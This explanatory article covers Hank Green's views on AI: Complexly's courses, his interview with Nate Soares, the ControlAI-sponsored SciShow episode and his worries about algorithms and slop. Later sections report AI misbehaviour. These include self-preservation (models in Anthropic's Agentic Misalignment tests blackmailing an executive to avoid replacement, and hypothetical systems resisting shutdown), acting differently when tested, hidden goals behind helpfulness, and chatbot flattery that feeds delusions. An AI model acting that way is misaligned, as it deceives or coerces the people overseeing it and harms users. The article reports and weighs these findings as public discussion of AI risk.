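# Hank Green on AI, AI risk and superintelligence

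## Hank Green's career, Complexly's AI courses and the novels

Hank Green (born 1980) is an American science communicator, novelist and entrepreneur. He and his older brother John, also a novelist, have run the YouTube channel Vlogbrothers since 2007. They also founded Complexly, the educational media company behind the video series Crash Course and SciShow. In 2025 Hank interviewed Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), about the danger of building machines smarter than people, and SciShow then ran a sponsored episode on the same theme. In August 2026 he apologised to his audience after viewers criticised his use of AI to research videos. Randolph described the backlash in *Hank Green AI controversy raises questions for science communicators*.

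Green is not a specialist in machine learning. He earned a biochemistry degree from Eckerd College in 2002 and then a master's in environmental studies from the University of Montana, with a thesis on the personal computer and the environmental movement. He built websites for a living. A class project from those years, an environmental technology blog called EcoGeek, grew into the company that is now Complexly. His views on AI are influential because of whom he reaches and because he has spent nearly two decades explaining technical subjects to people who would not otherwise seek them out.

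Vlogbrothers began as an experiment in which the brothers stopped writing to each other for all of 2007 and exchanged video messages every weekday instead. They kept the channel going, and it has more than 4 million subscribers. They also started VidCon, a conference for people who make and watch online video. Crash Course and SciShow followed in January 2012, with early money from YouTube. Crash Course roughly follows the American high-school curriculum, and at first Hank taught the sciences and John the humanities. SciShow answers science questions and reports science news, and Hank has been its main host.

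Complexly says its YouTube audience is 32 million. GEAR JRNL's *Hank Green Says Knowing His 'Crash Course' Videos Helped Millions of Students* (2026) gives the same number as a count of subscribers across the company's channels. The number of separate people is presumably smaller, since a student who follows both Crash Course and SciShow would count twice. The company's videos had passed 2 billion views by May 2025, according to MIT News' *3 Questions* (2025). Green also has 8 million followers on TikTok. He told MIT News that some people may come to SciShow "because they want to feel superior to people who don't know stuff". He ranked this motive below curiosity but did not dismiss it, since it at least points towards knowing more.

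### The change to a nonprofit

Hank and John Green owned Complexly until February 2026, when it became a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, the US tax category for charities. The brothers told the Associated Press (2026) that they had to give up any equity they held. A 501(c)(3) has no shareholders and may not pay its surplus to insiders, so nobody can now sell Complexly and keep the proceeds. Hank had already stepped down as chief executive in 2023. He now sits on the board and still hosts some shows. John is "founder emeritus", though he said he did not know what the title meant. Julie Walsh Smith runs the company, which has about 80 staff.

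Green's stated reason was to make the company's purpose plain. "Our goal isn't to build a big company and sell it someday," he told the Associated Press. He explained further to Nilay Patel, host of The Verge's business podcast Decoder, in the episode *Hank Green will gladly take billionaire money for education videos*. According to daily.dev's second-hand summary, Green argued that a for-profit company faces steady pressure to put educational material behind a paywall, or to give away a thin version and charge for the rest, and that nonprofit status insulates Complexly from this pressure. Smith was blunter about paywalls, saying "we're just never gonna do that". Tubefilter's *Hank and John Green are cultivating trust by turning their production company* (2026) discussed the decision in the context of the spread of AI slop, meaning video and text that people generate in bulk to collect views,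 which competes for attention with carefully researched lessons.

Complexly already got part of its money from philanthropy, which provided $4.8 million in 2025. Its share of YouTube advertising supplied about a tenth of revenue, and small monthly contributions from fans on Patreon supplied about another tenth. The company also sells silver Crash Course coins, some for thousands of dollars. Green said most of the buyers of the most expensive ones wanted to give more but had "felt a little weird" about donating to a business. These figures suggest that the change does more to rule out a future sale and attract donors than to free the company from dependence on advertisers.

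Complexly still needs viewers and donors. Green described the work as competition with "MrBeast and cat videos"; MrBeast makes some of YouTube's most popular stunt videos. The nonprofit's initial supporters include YouTube, the public broadcaster PBS and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. YouTube belongs to Google, which builds some of the leading AI models, so anyone weighing Complexly's coverage of AI has reason to keep that tie in mind. Green's attitude to audience size partly offsets the pressure to attract viewers. He has urged other creators not to hesitate to shrink their audiences on purpose, and YouTube asked him about that advice in a profile.

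### What the AI courses taught

Three terms recur in Green's and Complexly's work on AI. A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next; its developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT runs on one. Superintelligence means an AI that is better than the best humans at essentially every mental task. Nobody has built one, and Green's conversation with Soares is about whether anybody should. Alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue the aims its makers intend. In an introduction for students on the alignment courses run by the training organisation BlueDot, Daniel Eth writes that people work on alignment because, without such research, advanced systems might act in ways severely at odds with their designers' goals, which could plausibly result in an existential catastrophe.

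Complexly has taught two courses on AI, six years apart, and the differences between them are a fair measure of how much the subject changed.

Crash Course Artificial Intelligence, a twenty-episode series that Complexly made in association with PBS Digital Studios, came out in 2019. Jabril Ashe, a programmer and YouTuber, hosted it with a robot sidekick, John Green Bot. The course presented AI as software already in everyday use. The first episode opened with examples of banks using it to decide on loans, doctors to diagnose patients, phones to complete texts and YouTube to choose the next video. The course then covered neural networks, game playing and language modelling. The later episodes, as listed by the South Carolina public broadcaster SCETV, covered recommender systems, web search and five common types of algorithmic bias. Between these episodes, Ashe led practical sessions in which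 he built something, such as a film recommender or a program to tell cats from dogs.

The course's preview, from Crash Course, mentioned "great potential for peril" and gave that as a reason for everyone to understand the technology, programmers or not. But no episode title named alignment, superintelligence or human extinction as its subject, and the harm that got its own episode was bias. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the breadth of a human mind, came up mainly as something that did not exist. The finale, Crash Course's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence #20* (2019), came out three years before ChatGPT and looked back on a series that had spent much of its time explaining why there was no AGI of the kind seen in films. Its everyday examples were Siri, Apple's voice assistant, which often failed to understand people, and self-driving cars, in which nobody should yet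 fall asleep.

Crash Course returned to the subject in late 2025 with Futures of AI, a series hosted by Kousha Navidar. Its five episodes ran weekly from 19 November to 17 December, according to Series Reminder's *Crash Course Futures of AI*. In the preview, Crash Course said the series was shorter than the usual twelve or more episodes because AI was changing too fast and the channel does not respond to breaking news. It would teach the basics and leave viewers to follow events elsewhere. The channel also promised in the preview that "Crash Course will never tell you what to think".

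The first episode covers history, starting from Moore's law, the 1965 forecast of steady growth in computing power. The second, *How could AI transform society?*, contrasts booming economies and ample free time with "something a lot darker". The third, *How close are we to the worst case scenario?*, focuses on recursive progress, in which tools help people build better tools. If an AI becomes good enough at AI research to help build its successor, that successor may be even better at it, and capabilities could grow much faster than through human effort alone. The pace also depends on limits such as the supply of chips and the time experiments take, so the loop could be slow. The last episode, *How Should AI Be Governed?*, ranges from the internal policies of AI laboratories to international treaties.

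The fourth episode deals most directly with extinction risk, the possibility that AI systems beyond human control kill everyone. Its published description, Crash Course's *The Alignment Problem Explained* (2025), opens with the question of whether a robot devoted to a good cause could end up destroying the world, followed by the answer "Well, maybe." The episode then goes through four steps in about ten minutes, each based on an idea that has a standard formulation in the field.

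It begins with misuse, where the machine does exactly what its user wants but the user wants something bad. The series preview lists misinformation, surveillance and authoritarianism among the harms to be covered. Solving alignment does not remove this danger and might make it worse, because an AI that reliably does what its operator wants will also do so for a bad operator.

Misalignment comes next. Developers cannot write "be good" as a formula, so they reward behaviour they can measure, and the system learns whatever earned the reward. That is usually close to what they meant, but a gap that hardly matters in a weak system can matter a great deal in a strong one. Complexly's 2019 finale had already mentioned a milder, everyday problem of this kind, without calling it misalignment, when it complained that the videos YouTube and Netflix recommend "often aren't what we really want to watch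 next". A recommender can do well on its own measure, such as time spent watching, and still serve the viewer poorly.

The episode's third step, on instrumental goals, answers the riddle about the well-meaning robot. Staying switched on, gathering resources and preventing anyone from changing its objective will help a system whatever its ultimate goal. A robot built to plant trees cannot plant them after someone turns it off, so if it plans ahead and planting trees is its only goal, it has a reason to resist, even without malice or a will to live. The argument is strongest for a system that pursues one fixed aim over a long period. Sceptics doubt that training on human writing and human feedback produces such a single-minded system, and logic alone cannot settle how real systems turn out. The episode spends nearly six minutes on misalignment and instrumental goals together, and less than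 two on misuse.

It ends with what the chapter title calls the case for the precautionary principle. In its common form, the principle holds that when an activity might do grave and irreversible harm, people should guard against that harm even if they are uncertain about it. Applied to AI, this means companies should show that a powerful system is safe before they build it, and critics do not have to prove it deadly. The usual objection is that caution can also harm people, such as patients who go without a drug that AI would have helped to find, so a rule that counts only the risks of acting will mislead. The reply is that people can make up for a delay later but cannot recover from extinction. This is a good reply if the chance of extinction is more than negligible, which the two sides dispute.

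Crash Course promises not to tell viewers what to think. It can lay out the case for precaution without breaking that promise, but it took a position of sorts when it warned in the description that even well-intentioned AI could go wrong "unless we do something about it". That advice is not necessarily Green's. He still co-owned the company at the time, but he did not host the series.

Crash Course thanks its Patreon patrons by name in the episode's description and mentions no other funder there. The description ends with a postscript that Crash Course attached to the whole series. It begins "Wondering if we used AI to create this series? Nope!" and then extends the claim to all of Complexly's videos: "Every Complexly video is lovingly, painstakingly human-made." Complexly published this about nine months before the dispute over Green's own use of ChatGPT.

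### The novels and the MIT address

Green's two novels, both bestsellers, are more fully his own work than the courses. In *An Absolutely Remarkable Thing* (2018), a young designer, April May, finds a huge armoured figure on a Manhattan pavement in the middle of the night. She takes it for a sculpture, names it Carl and makes a joking video about it with a friend. By morning she is famous, because identical Carls have appeared in cities all over the world and everybody has seen her video. People then begin to share a dream full of puzzles, which they can solve only by pooling what they know. Much of the book is about how fame affects April. She likes it, defends the Carls on television against Peter Petrawicki, a commentator who treats them as a threat, and loses people close to her as her public self takes over.

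The sequel, *A Beautifully Foolish Endeavor* (2020), has several narrators, including Carl. Carl is a nonhuman intelligence whose task is to keep humanity from destroying itself while interfering as little as possible. A rival intelligence will take over if Carl fails. It would also keep people alive, but by steering what they do, so they would not really govern themselves. The human antagonist is Altus, a company headed by Petrawicki that sells access to a virtual world so absorbing that customers lose interest in the ordinary one. April's friends have to deal with the company and the rival intelligence at the same time.

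In May 2025 Green gave the commencement address at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and that day he told MIT News about the thinking behind it, which concerned AI. He said humanity was in "a super-weird moment" in relation to its own power, and he compared the combined effect of AI, biotechnology and communications with the arrival of nuclear weapons and energy. He noted that people once powered the world with their muscles and that machines now do most of that work. If the same thing happens to intelligence, he said, people will still have "a near-monopoly on meaning, and what we mean to each other", and he thought the many who would say they will have a monopoly on "nothing" were badly wrong. His reason was that everything anyone builds, from a playlist for a friend to the Human Genome Project, is ultimately for somebody.

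He seems to have kept a similar view. In the Decoder interview nine months later, according to daily.dev's summary, he expected the liberal arts to matter more as AI makes technical work cheap. Both remarks concern what people would have left to do and care about if machines did most of the thinking. Both depend on the assumption that machines would keep working for people, which Soares disputes.

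## Superintelligence: the conversation with Nate Soares and the sponsored SciShow episode

Green interviewed Soares in the autumn of 2025 for *ChatGPT isn't Smart. It's something Much Weirder*, a 75-minute video on his personal YouTube channel, hankschannel. Soares had just published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI. *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that also makes videos about AI risk, describes how the two men spent years on research, decided it would be too little, too late, and turned to warning the public. Their book became a New York Times bestseller. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recommended it, but it also got many negative reviews.

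### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The argument starts from how companies make AI. Engineers write the training program but not the model itself, which is a collection of billions of numbers that the program adjusts a little at a time until the output scores better. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), Soares discussed why such systems are "grown not crafted" and therefore hard to predict and control. Developers can't fix a model by finding the faulty line of code, as they could with ordinary software, so they mostly train it some more and check whether it behaves better.

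Soares and Yudkowsky then argue that this kind of training produces drives nobody chose. They compare it to human evolution, an analogy Soares also discussed on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Natural selection favoured traits that left more descendants, but people came to want sweet food and sex, which used to lead to descendants, rather than descendants above all else. Once they had the technology, they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. A model that learns to give helpful answers may likewise acquire drives that produce helpful answers in training but other behaviour once it has more options.

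The analogy with evolution is imperfect because AI developers can look ahead, inspect their models and retrain them, and evolution could do none of this. But developers can only reward behaviour they observe. A model whose goal is to help and a model that acts helpful only because this serves another goal may behave identically until helping no longer serves that other goal. Telling them apart would require reliable ways of looking inside a model.

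The next step in the argument is that a superintelligence with such drives, like a robot built only to plant trees, would have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, and that people would be in the way of both. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky predicted that "an actually smarter and uncaring entity" would find quick and reliable ways to kill everybody. The machine might care about people slightly, which could be enough for it to spare them if keeping them alive took very little of its resources. Soares and Yudkowsky think this unlikely, since very few of the drives it could end up with would involve people living well.

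Yudkowsky said in the same talk that he would expect people to solve alignment with "unlimited time and unlimited retries". Engineers normally learn from failures, but a failure with superintelligence would leave nobody to learn from it. Companies can practise on weaker systems, and much of the case for optimism depends on this. Soares objects that these systems cannot overpower anyone, and the companies' methods must then work the first time on a system that can. He compares the problem to computer security, where a defence that handles ordinary accidents can still fail against an opponent who searches for a gap.

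In Bateman and Soares (2025), *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, Soares argued that the US, China and other countries should jointly ban research towards superintelligence. He thinks a ban in one country would not be enough, because a superintelligence built anywhere would kill people everywhere. For the same reason, no country would gain by building it first, so rival governments would have a motive to agree to a ban if they believed him.

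The book's title is true only if every one of these steps holds almost without exception, but the ban can be justified by much less. Someone who thought each step only fairly likely could still estimate a risk of extinction far higher than any government would accept from a power station. That person could find the title overconfident and still support the policy, or at least think the argument deserves a large audience.

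### What Green accepted and resisted

Green's choice of title suggests that he accepted the first step, or found it the most interesting one. At least one viewer also accepted the point, writing after watching *ChatGPT isn't Smart. It's something Much Weirder* that "grown not built" was the more accurate description. The viewer also remembered a story Soares told near the end about acquaintances at AI laboratories who come home as if they had seen a ghost and ask him what to do. They stop asking after he tells them to quit.

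It is less clear how hard Green pushed back. The blogger fromjason complained in *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (3 December 2025) that Green was "outright gushing" and brought no critical lens to the interview. But he later wrote in the same essay that Green "kept asking questions that Nate didn't seem to like", or could not answer, and that Green kept suggesting ordinary explanations while Soares steered him towards exotic ones. Because fromjason was criticising Green, his description of these questions is more credible than his complaint about gushing. Green was probably friendly to Soares but unconvinced by his conclusion, which would fit what Green wrote the following spring.

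That same season Green had praised an 80,000 Hours video about the episode in July 2025 when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". He told his subscribers to "watch this video and then watch it a second time" so that YouTube would recommend it to everyone. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* says he had not promoted anyone else's channel to them this way in the previous year, but reports no clear rise in views afterwards. 80,000 Hours had also made a more popular video about a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, but Green singled out the one about a company losing control of a product already on sale.

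### "We've Lost Control of AI"

Green hosted the SciShow episode, which followed the interview. Its main theme was that people are building systems they do not understand. *Zebras all the way down*, a draft on fromjason's wiki, includes a rough transcription of part of the episode. Green said that computer code can mimic a person's agency "without us really knowing how", compared it to a black box and called it "a math mystery". He supported the theme with an essay by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and an example from Anthropic's tests of whether its models could help make biological weapons. He also compared the development of AI with the Manhattan Project, mentioned OpenAI's result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and cited a public warning about AI signed by scientists and company heads.

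Green's claim is correct if "understand" means being able to explain why a model's billions of numbers yield one answer and not another, which engineers often cannot do. Critics who reply that AI is just software are also correct, in the sense that engineers know exactly what arithmetic a model performs and how they trained it.

ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, paid for the episode. At the end Green directed viewers to the group, and the video's description encouraged them to use its tools for writing to lawmakers. The Washington Post reported in April 2026 that the episode had 1.8 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel had collected just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, told the Post that there was a "massive awareness gap with the public". The Philadelphia Inquirer carried the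 Post article as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

SciShow had also produced *AI Doesn't Need To Be Self-Aware To Be Dangerous* in partnership with the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk. Stefan Chin hosted the episode, which drew about 195,000 views.

ControlAI (2026) reported 14 videos with outside creators between December 2024 and January 2026. In that period, more than 30,000 people used its tools to send over 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers. These totals cover the whole campaign, and nobody has published the SciShow episode's share.

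### The charges against the episode

Carl Brown, a software professional since the 1980s who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, responded with a video called *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts*. In December 2025 he followed it with *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*, which also criticised the channels Kurzgesagt and Kyle Hill. His case overlaps with fromjason's. At its strongest, their shared argument is roughly that people trust SciShow to tell them what scientists have established, yet it took money from a campaign group to present an unestablished threat to humanity as urgent. According to the Post, most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims that such a danger is imminent. The two critics also argue that AI companies benefit when the public sees their products as almost godlike, while people those products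 are already harming get less attention.

fromjason wrote that "the video itself is the advertisement," because the sponsor paid for a video about its own cause instead of buying a slot in a video of the channel's choosing. This seems broadly right, since the subject, the evidence and the call to action all matched ControlAI's campaign. The episode disclosed the sponsorship, which is how both critics learned of it. ControlAI's influence on the script is less clear. For ControlAI's video with the animation channel Rational Animations, Miotti worked on the script and ControlAI gave "extensive feedback" over several rounds, according to the channel's *RA x ControlAI video*. SciShow may have kept more control, but Complexly has not published the terms.

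fromjason accuses Green of reading out the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* almost word for word but leaving out the one word that mattered, "extinction". The statement, a single sentence from 2023, calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. fromjason's own draft transcription shows that Green did not misquote it. Green said in his own words that the signatories were warning about "addressing the risk of AI", then said "quote" and began reading from "should be a global priority".

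The word "extinction" is still missing, and viewers could not have learned from that passage what the signatories feared. fromjason reports that the word was also missing from the video's description, though it appears three times on the ControlAI page linked there. He suspects the aim was to worry people enough to click without making them ask questions, but allows that Green may have been embarrassed. There is no evidence for either motive. The omission is still odd, because ControlAI prides itself on telling lawmakers about extinction "without mincing words".

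Green said that Nobel Prize winners had signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. fromjason, relying on Brown, replied that Green had cited the wrong document, that the laureates had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines instead, and that the Center's statement was a lobbying tool for company executives. fromjason is mistaken about the laureates. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the physics prize in 2024, and Demis Hassabis, who shared the chemistry prize that year, are first and third on the Center's list of signatories. Both signed before they won. Brown's own list of sources names Hinton as a signatory of both documents but does not mention Hassabis.

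The one-sentence statement also predates the Red Lines call by more than two years, so it is not a cut-down version of that text, although fromjason implies that it is by calling the Red Lines call "the original document". The organisers launched the call on 22 September 2025, according to their press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The Center for AI Safety itself signed the Red Lines call.

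Brown has a better point about what Green could have used. The Red Lines call had ten Nobel laureates behind it at its launch, against two for the statement. It covers engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations. It does not contain the word "extinction", but it warns that people may find it increasingly hard to keep meaningful control of AI. It would have been well suited to an episode about losing control, and given viewers a much fuller idea of what worries people.

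**Critics said the episode drew attention away from present harms.** Writing from Savannah, Georgia, a former slave port, fromjason noticed that tourists take ghost tours of its mansions and hear little about the slaves. He thinks stories of an AI apocalypse distract people in the same way. Brown accuses SciShow of playing down "practical and visible" problems, including lawsuits over suicides that followed conversations with chatbots, sexual images made with AI, job cuts and police surveillance.

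These harms are real, but the claim that talk of extinction crowds them out needs evidence, and the little there is points the other way. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, told the Post that the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI, behind job losses and the effect on relationships. The effect on policymakers may be different. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told the paper that money pouring into the rival camps had polarised the field and weakened policy when civil rights needed more attention. SciShow could easily have spent more of the episode on harms that viewers might already have experienced.

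One criticism was that the episode served regulatory capture, in which regulation ends up serving the companies it should restrain. fromjason says ControlAI is lobbying Congress for a system of AI licences, which the largest companies could afford but makers of free, open models could not. Brown said ControlAI seemed to him to be acting "as a propaganda arm of the AI industry".

ControlAI's stated aims are hard to reconcile with this. The group wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, which the leading companies are racing to build. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimated in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that about $50 million a year would give ControlAI a concrete chance of securing a ban within a few years. Much of the industry treats such groups as opponents. The Post reported that political committees with backing from Meta and OpenAI have attacked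 "doomers" and accused them of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic.

That accusation is itself a charge of regulatory capture, and the fact that it comes from competitors is not reason enough to dismiss it. A licensing law could well entrench the largest companies, whatever its supporters intended. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who is alarmed about AI himself, told the Post that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies". fromjason is also right that ControlAI's money is hard to trace. Its *About Us* page lists no funders, and its American arm is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors publicly. ControlAI's campaign could therefore help large companies by accident, though there is no good evidence that it was designed to.

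Brown also disputed particular facts. He said the comparison with the Manhattan Project was wrong, and the dates in his source list suggest why. Scientists announced nuclear fission in January 1939 and the US dropped two atomic bombs in August 1945, whereas neural networks go back many decades. The comparison looks different if you count from modern language models instead. His objection to the Anthropic example is stronger. Anthropic had turned off the model's safeguards for that test, so the result is evidence of what the model can do, but not much evidence of how the version on sale behaves.

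His complaint about the mathematical olympiad was about OpenAI's announcement of its result, for which the organisers had rebuked the company. The complaint casts little doubt on what such systems could do. A Google DeepMind model also reached the gold-medal standard at the July 2025 contest, and the olympiad's own graders marked its answers.

### Green's own view of extinction risk

The interview and the episode don't establish what Green himself believed, because he was hosting someone else's argument in the first and presenting a sponsored script in the second. The plainest account of his own opinion is the written statement he gave the Post for its April 2026 article. He wrote that he wanted viewers to understand an increasingly powerful technology by hearing a variety of opinions about it, and he pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with Soares, Senator Bernie Sanders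 and critics of AI hype. The critics he interviewed included the computer scientist Cal Newport.

"I take all of these points of view seriously," he wrote. "Me, personally, I dunno." He leaned towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us", and said that he was "a very optimistic person" and that the technology was "very weird".

In 2025 Green called language models weird, urged people to watch a video about a chatbot going wrong and hosted an episode about losing control of AI. In April 2026 he still found the technology weird and doubted that it would kill everyone. These views are compatible, since AI could escape its makers' control in many ways that fall far short of extinction, so his later remarks don't show that he had retreated from his position in the autumn.

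The sponsorship is harder to defend because Green lent his reputation to ControlAI, which exists to prevent extinction, a few months before he wrote that he leaned towards finding the idea silly. Exposing viewers to several views is a good reason to interview Soares, but a weaker reason to ask them to join one side's campaign. Some of them would probably have liked to know Green's own opinion before being asked.

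Green gave optimism as his reason, which describes his temperament more than it answers Soares. Answering Soares would require evidence on whether AI systems act on aims nobody intended, and whether they do so more as they become more capable. If they rarely do, or if developers can train the tendency away, the second step of the book's argument fails and the rest has little support.

Some evidence comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which The Philadelphia Inquirer's article also mentions. Researchers gave 16 models from several developers access to email at invented companies. In one scenario, the model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive called off the replacement. Direct instructions against such behaviour made it rarer but did not eliminate it. Models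 often acknowledged that blackmail was unethical and went ahead anyway.

Soares worries about this kind of gap between the right conduct a model can describe and what it does. It is less clear that the models had aims of their own. Anthropic had built the scenario to leave them few other options, and they may have been pursuing the task they were given without regard for anyone in the way. That would still be dangerous, but it would probably be easier to train out than a hidden goal.

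It is harder to establish whether the tendency grows with capability. Better behaviour in tests would not settle the question, because models' output sometimes mentions that they may be in a test, and a model that behaves well because its situation looks like a test would produce the same results as one that has improved.

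## AI companies, recommendation algorithms, the investment boom and water use

Green doubts that AI will kill everyone, but he thinks it already determines much of what people see. "We are all controlled by AI all of the time already," he told Patel on Decoder in February 2026, adding that this had been true for ten years. He meant recommendation algorithms, the software platforms use to choose what each user sees next.

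### What recommendation algorithms reward

A recommendation algorithm predicts what a viewer will do with a video, such as click on it, keep watching or leave a comment. The platform shows the video to some people, records what they do, and shows it to more people if the results are good. What the platform measures therefore determines which videos do well.

More than a decade ago, YouTube changed its main measure from clicks to watch time, and Green saw a whole class of animators lose their audiences. If one viewer in twenty clicks on a ten-minute video and watches half of it on average, each showing earns a quarter of a minute of watching. To match that, a one-minute animation would need one viewer in four to click and watch to the end. Animation is slow and expensive, so most animators couldn't just make longer films, and many stopped making animations.

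TikTok's software learns what a viewer likes faster than YouTube's because its videos are short. Green estimated in 2025 that a viewer gets through about 40 of them in the time it takes to watch one YouTube video. A weak video of his on YouTube still reaches perhaps 30% of his usual audience, while on TikTok it may reach 3%. This helps newcomers find an audience very quickly, but it makes established creators easy to replace. On Decoder he described people who post happily for about six months just to be heard, then need to pay rent, burn out and are replaced by someone else who will work for attention.

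Green's larger worry is that viewers are giving up the choice of what to watch. YouTube's software chooses which thumbnails to show, but the viewer still picks one. On TikTok, Instagram Reels and YouTube Shorts, the next video plays automatically. He said that people prefer this, and that later generations will find it "pretty cringey" that people gave up the choice.

Green argued that what people pay attention to builds their values and worldview. He classed curiosity, human interest and cuteness as "pro-social" ways to hold attention. The antisocial ways include making people feel superior, making them feel like victims, and telling them that something widely considered good, such as vaccines, is secretly bad. Software that measures only attention will reward both kinds alike. Green joked that YouTube might respond to someone's interest in rocket ships by suggesting transphobia. He had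 been kinder about the wish to feel superior when he spoke to MIT News the year before, since it brought some people to SciShow.

Green partly accepts the objection that the algorithm gives people what they choose, and he tells other creators that its only inputs are human decisions. But he argues that what someone wants in the moment can differ a lot from what is good for them. That explains quite well why people waste evenings on their feeds. It is harder to show that feeds change people's convictions rather than merely reach people who already hold them, and Green gave Decoder no evidence on this point.

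Green would like platforms to favour pro-social videos, but he wasn't sure anyone could program them to. He also expected people to accuse companies of putting a "finger on this scale". He thought this complaint unfair because companies already decide what billions of people see, and nobody objects when they do it to make as much money as possible. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't settle who should decide which videos are pro-social.

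Green called himself "the most biased person you can talk to about YouTube". YouTube pays creators 55% of the advertising revenue from their ordinary videos, which he finds far more dependable than Instagram's changing bonuses. But he criticised YouTube for training AI on creators' videos under a licence they had no real choice but to accept, and said he got "radio silence" in reply. In August 2026 Pajiba quoted him as saying of AI models more generally that "the way these models were trained deeply disturbs me".

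### Sora 2 and slop

Green's angriest criticism of an AI product was of Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator. He had been scrolling through "SlopTok", the part of TikTok where people post Sora 2 videos, including ones of Martin Luther King Jr. using Gen Z slang and an old woman arguing with police about her pet bear. He captioned his response "Give me a single reason why Sora2 should exist", according to The Daily Dot's *Pure fad, pure novelty*.

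Green called Sora 2 a "lawsuit magnet" because it could produce fake videos of celebrities and historical figures, and he thought OpenAI should bear some responsibility even though users write the prompts. He also said "friction matters". People with enough skill and patience could fake a video long before Sora 2, but far more people will do it if it takes only a one-sentence prompt.

Green does not object to everything people make with AI. He told Decoder that slop is what you get when "you typed a prompt in and then you posted it". His example was a fake doorbell-camera video of a baby saving a cat from a bear, which might get 10 million views. He contrasted it with a good website built with Lovable, a tool that writes software from a plain description. The person who made the website may not have written any code but still had to decide how it should look and imagine how visitors would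 use it.

Patel tested this distinction with the example of a video series in which Moses is a vlogger crossing the Red Sea. Green conceded that the series was slop "in its way" but credited somebody with a clever idea. Under his definition, slop is a matter of degree and depends on effort and judgment that viewers can't see directly.

Green told Patel he was "not that worried" about slop because he thinks viewers will usually sense AI content and will tire of anything that is cheap to make. Patel objected that users can't tell TikTok or Instagram to stop showing it, and that time spent watching a dancing cat is time taken away from Green's videos. Green expected slop to survive, especially in short videos, where people may often not know they are watching AI. But he hoped the wider public would come to want reliable work, as newspaper readers did after the sensational press of the nineteenth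 century. By his own account, that change wasn't complete until about 1980, so even if he is right, slop could persist for decades.

The Daily Dot reported in March 2026 that OpenAI was ending the Sora app. This fits Green's view that the app was a fad, though people can watch generated video in many other places.

### The harms Green ranks above superintelligence

Green gave a much longer list of dangers in *This is Going to be Very Messy*, a video that ends with an interview with Cal Newport. An unsigned summary, *Hank Green on AI's Real Danger, Who Controls How We See Reality*, sorts the dangers by when they might arrive, though its wording may not be Green's.

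| Period | Harms on the list |
|---|---|
| Present | Slop, algorithmic bias, flattery that feeds psychosis, theft of creative work, users getting round safeguards, energy costs |
| Near future | An economic bubble, loss of shared facts, concentrated power, models that degrade by training on AI output, qualifications that mean less |
| Distant future | No entry-level work to learn from, weaker thinking skills, autonomous warfare, mass unemployment, superintelligence |

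Green reportedly worries about superintelligence, but he worries more about a few companies gaining the power to define reality for everyone else. He thinks AI does the reverse of social media, which split people into many audiences, because billions of people may get their understanding of the world from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. His example was Elon Musk saying that Grok would influence people to have more babies.

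It is reasonable to see chatbots as a further step beyond recommendation algorithms, because a feed selects from things that many people made, while a chatbot composes the answer itself. Its owner can change how it answers a question for every user at once, and a user who sees only one answer has little to compare it with. Competition limits this power, since people who distrust Grok can use ChatGPT, but they first have to notice that something is wrong.

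The psychosis on the list refers to delusions that grow because a chatbot keeps agreeing with the person who has them. Green reportedly hears from people who believe, after such conversations, that they have made great scientific discoveries. Developers train models to be helpful, and users tend to reward agreement, so a model can learn to flatter even though nobody wanted it to. Green told Decoder that no one had predicted this result. That is probably too strong, since researchers had already studied flattery by chatbots, but he drew a sensible lesson. He expects the worst effects of AI to be ones that people aren't preparing for, as happened with social media.

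His worry about apprenticeship is easier to test. Junior designers get good at their jobs by drawing bad logos, and junior lawyers by doing basic research. If AI does that work more cheaply, each firm saves money by not hiring beginners, but five or ten years later the profession runs short of experienced people. No firm has much reason to prevent this, because a competitor can hire away the people it trains.

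### Newport's claim that scaling had hit a wall

Newport gave Green a more sceptical view. He had already said on his podcast, Deep Questions, that the media and technologists "no longer seem so certain that everything is about to change". In Green's video, according to the unsigned summary, Newport compared the largest models to Formula 1 cars, impressive but impractical. He expected the profits to come from smaller, specialised models, some able to run on a phone.

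If he is right, new companies could enter the market cheaply and today's leaders would lose their advantage. That would also make it harder to concentrate power over what people believe, which is Green's main worry, so the two halves of the video support different conclusions.

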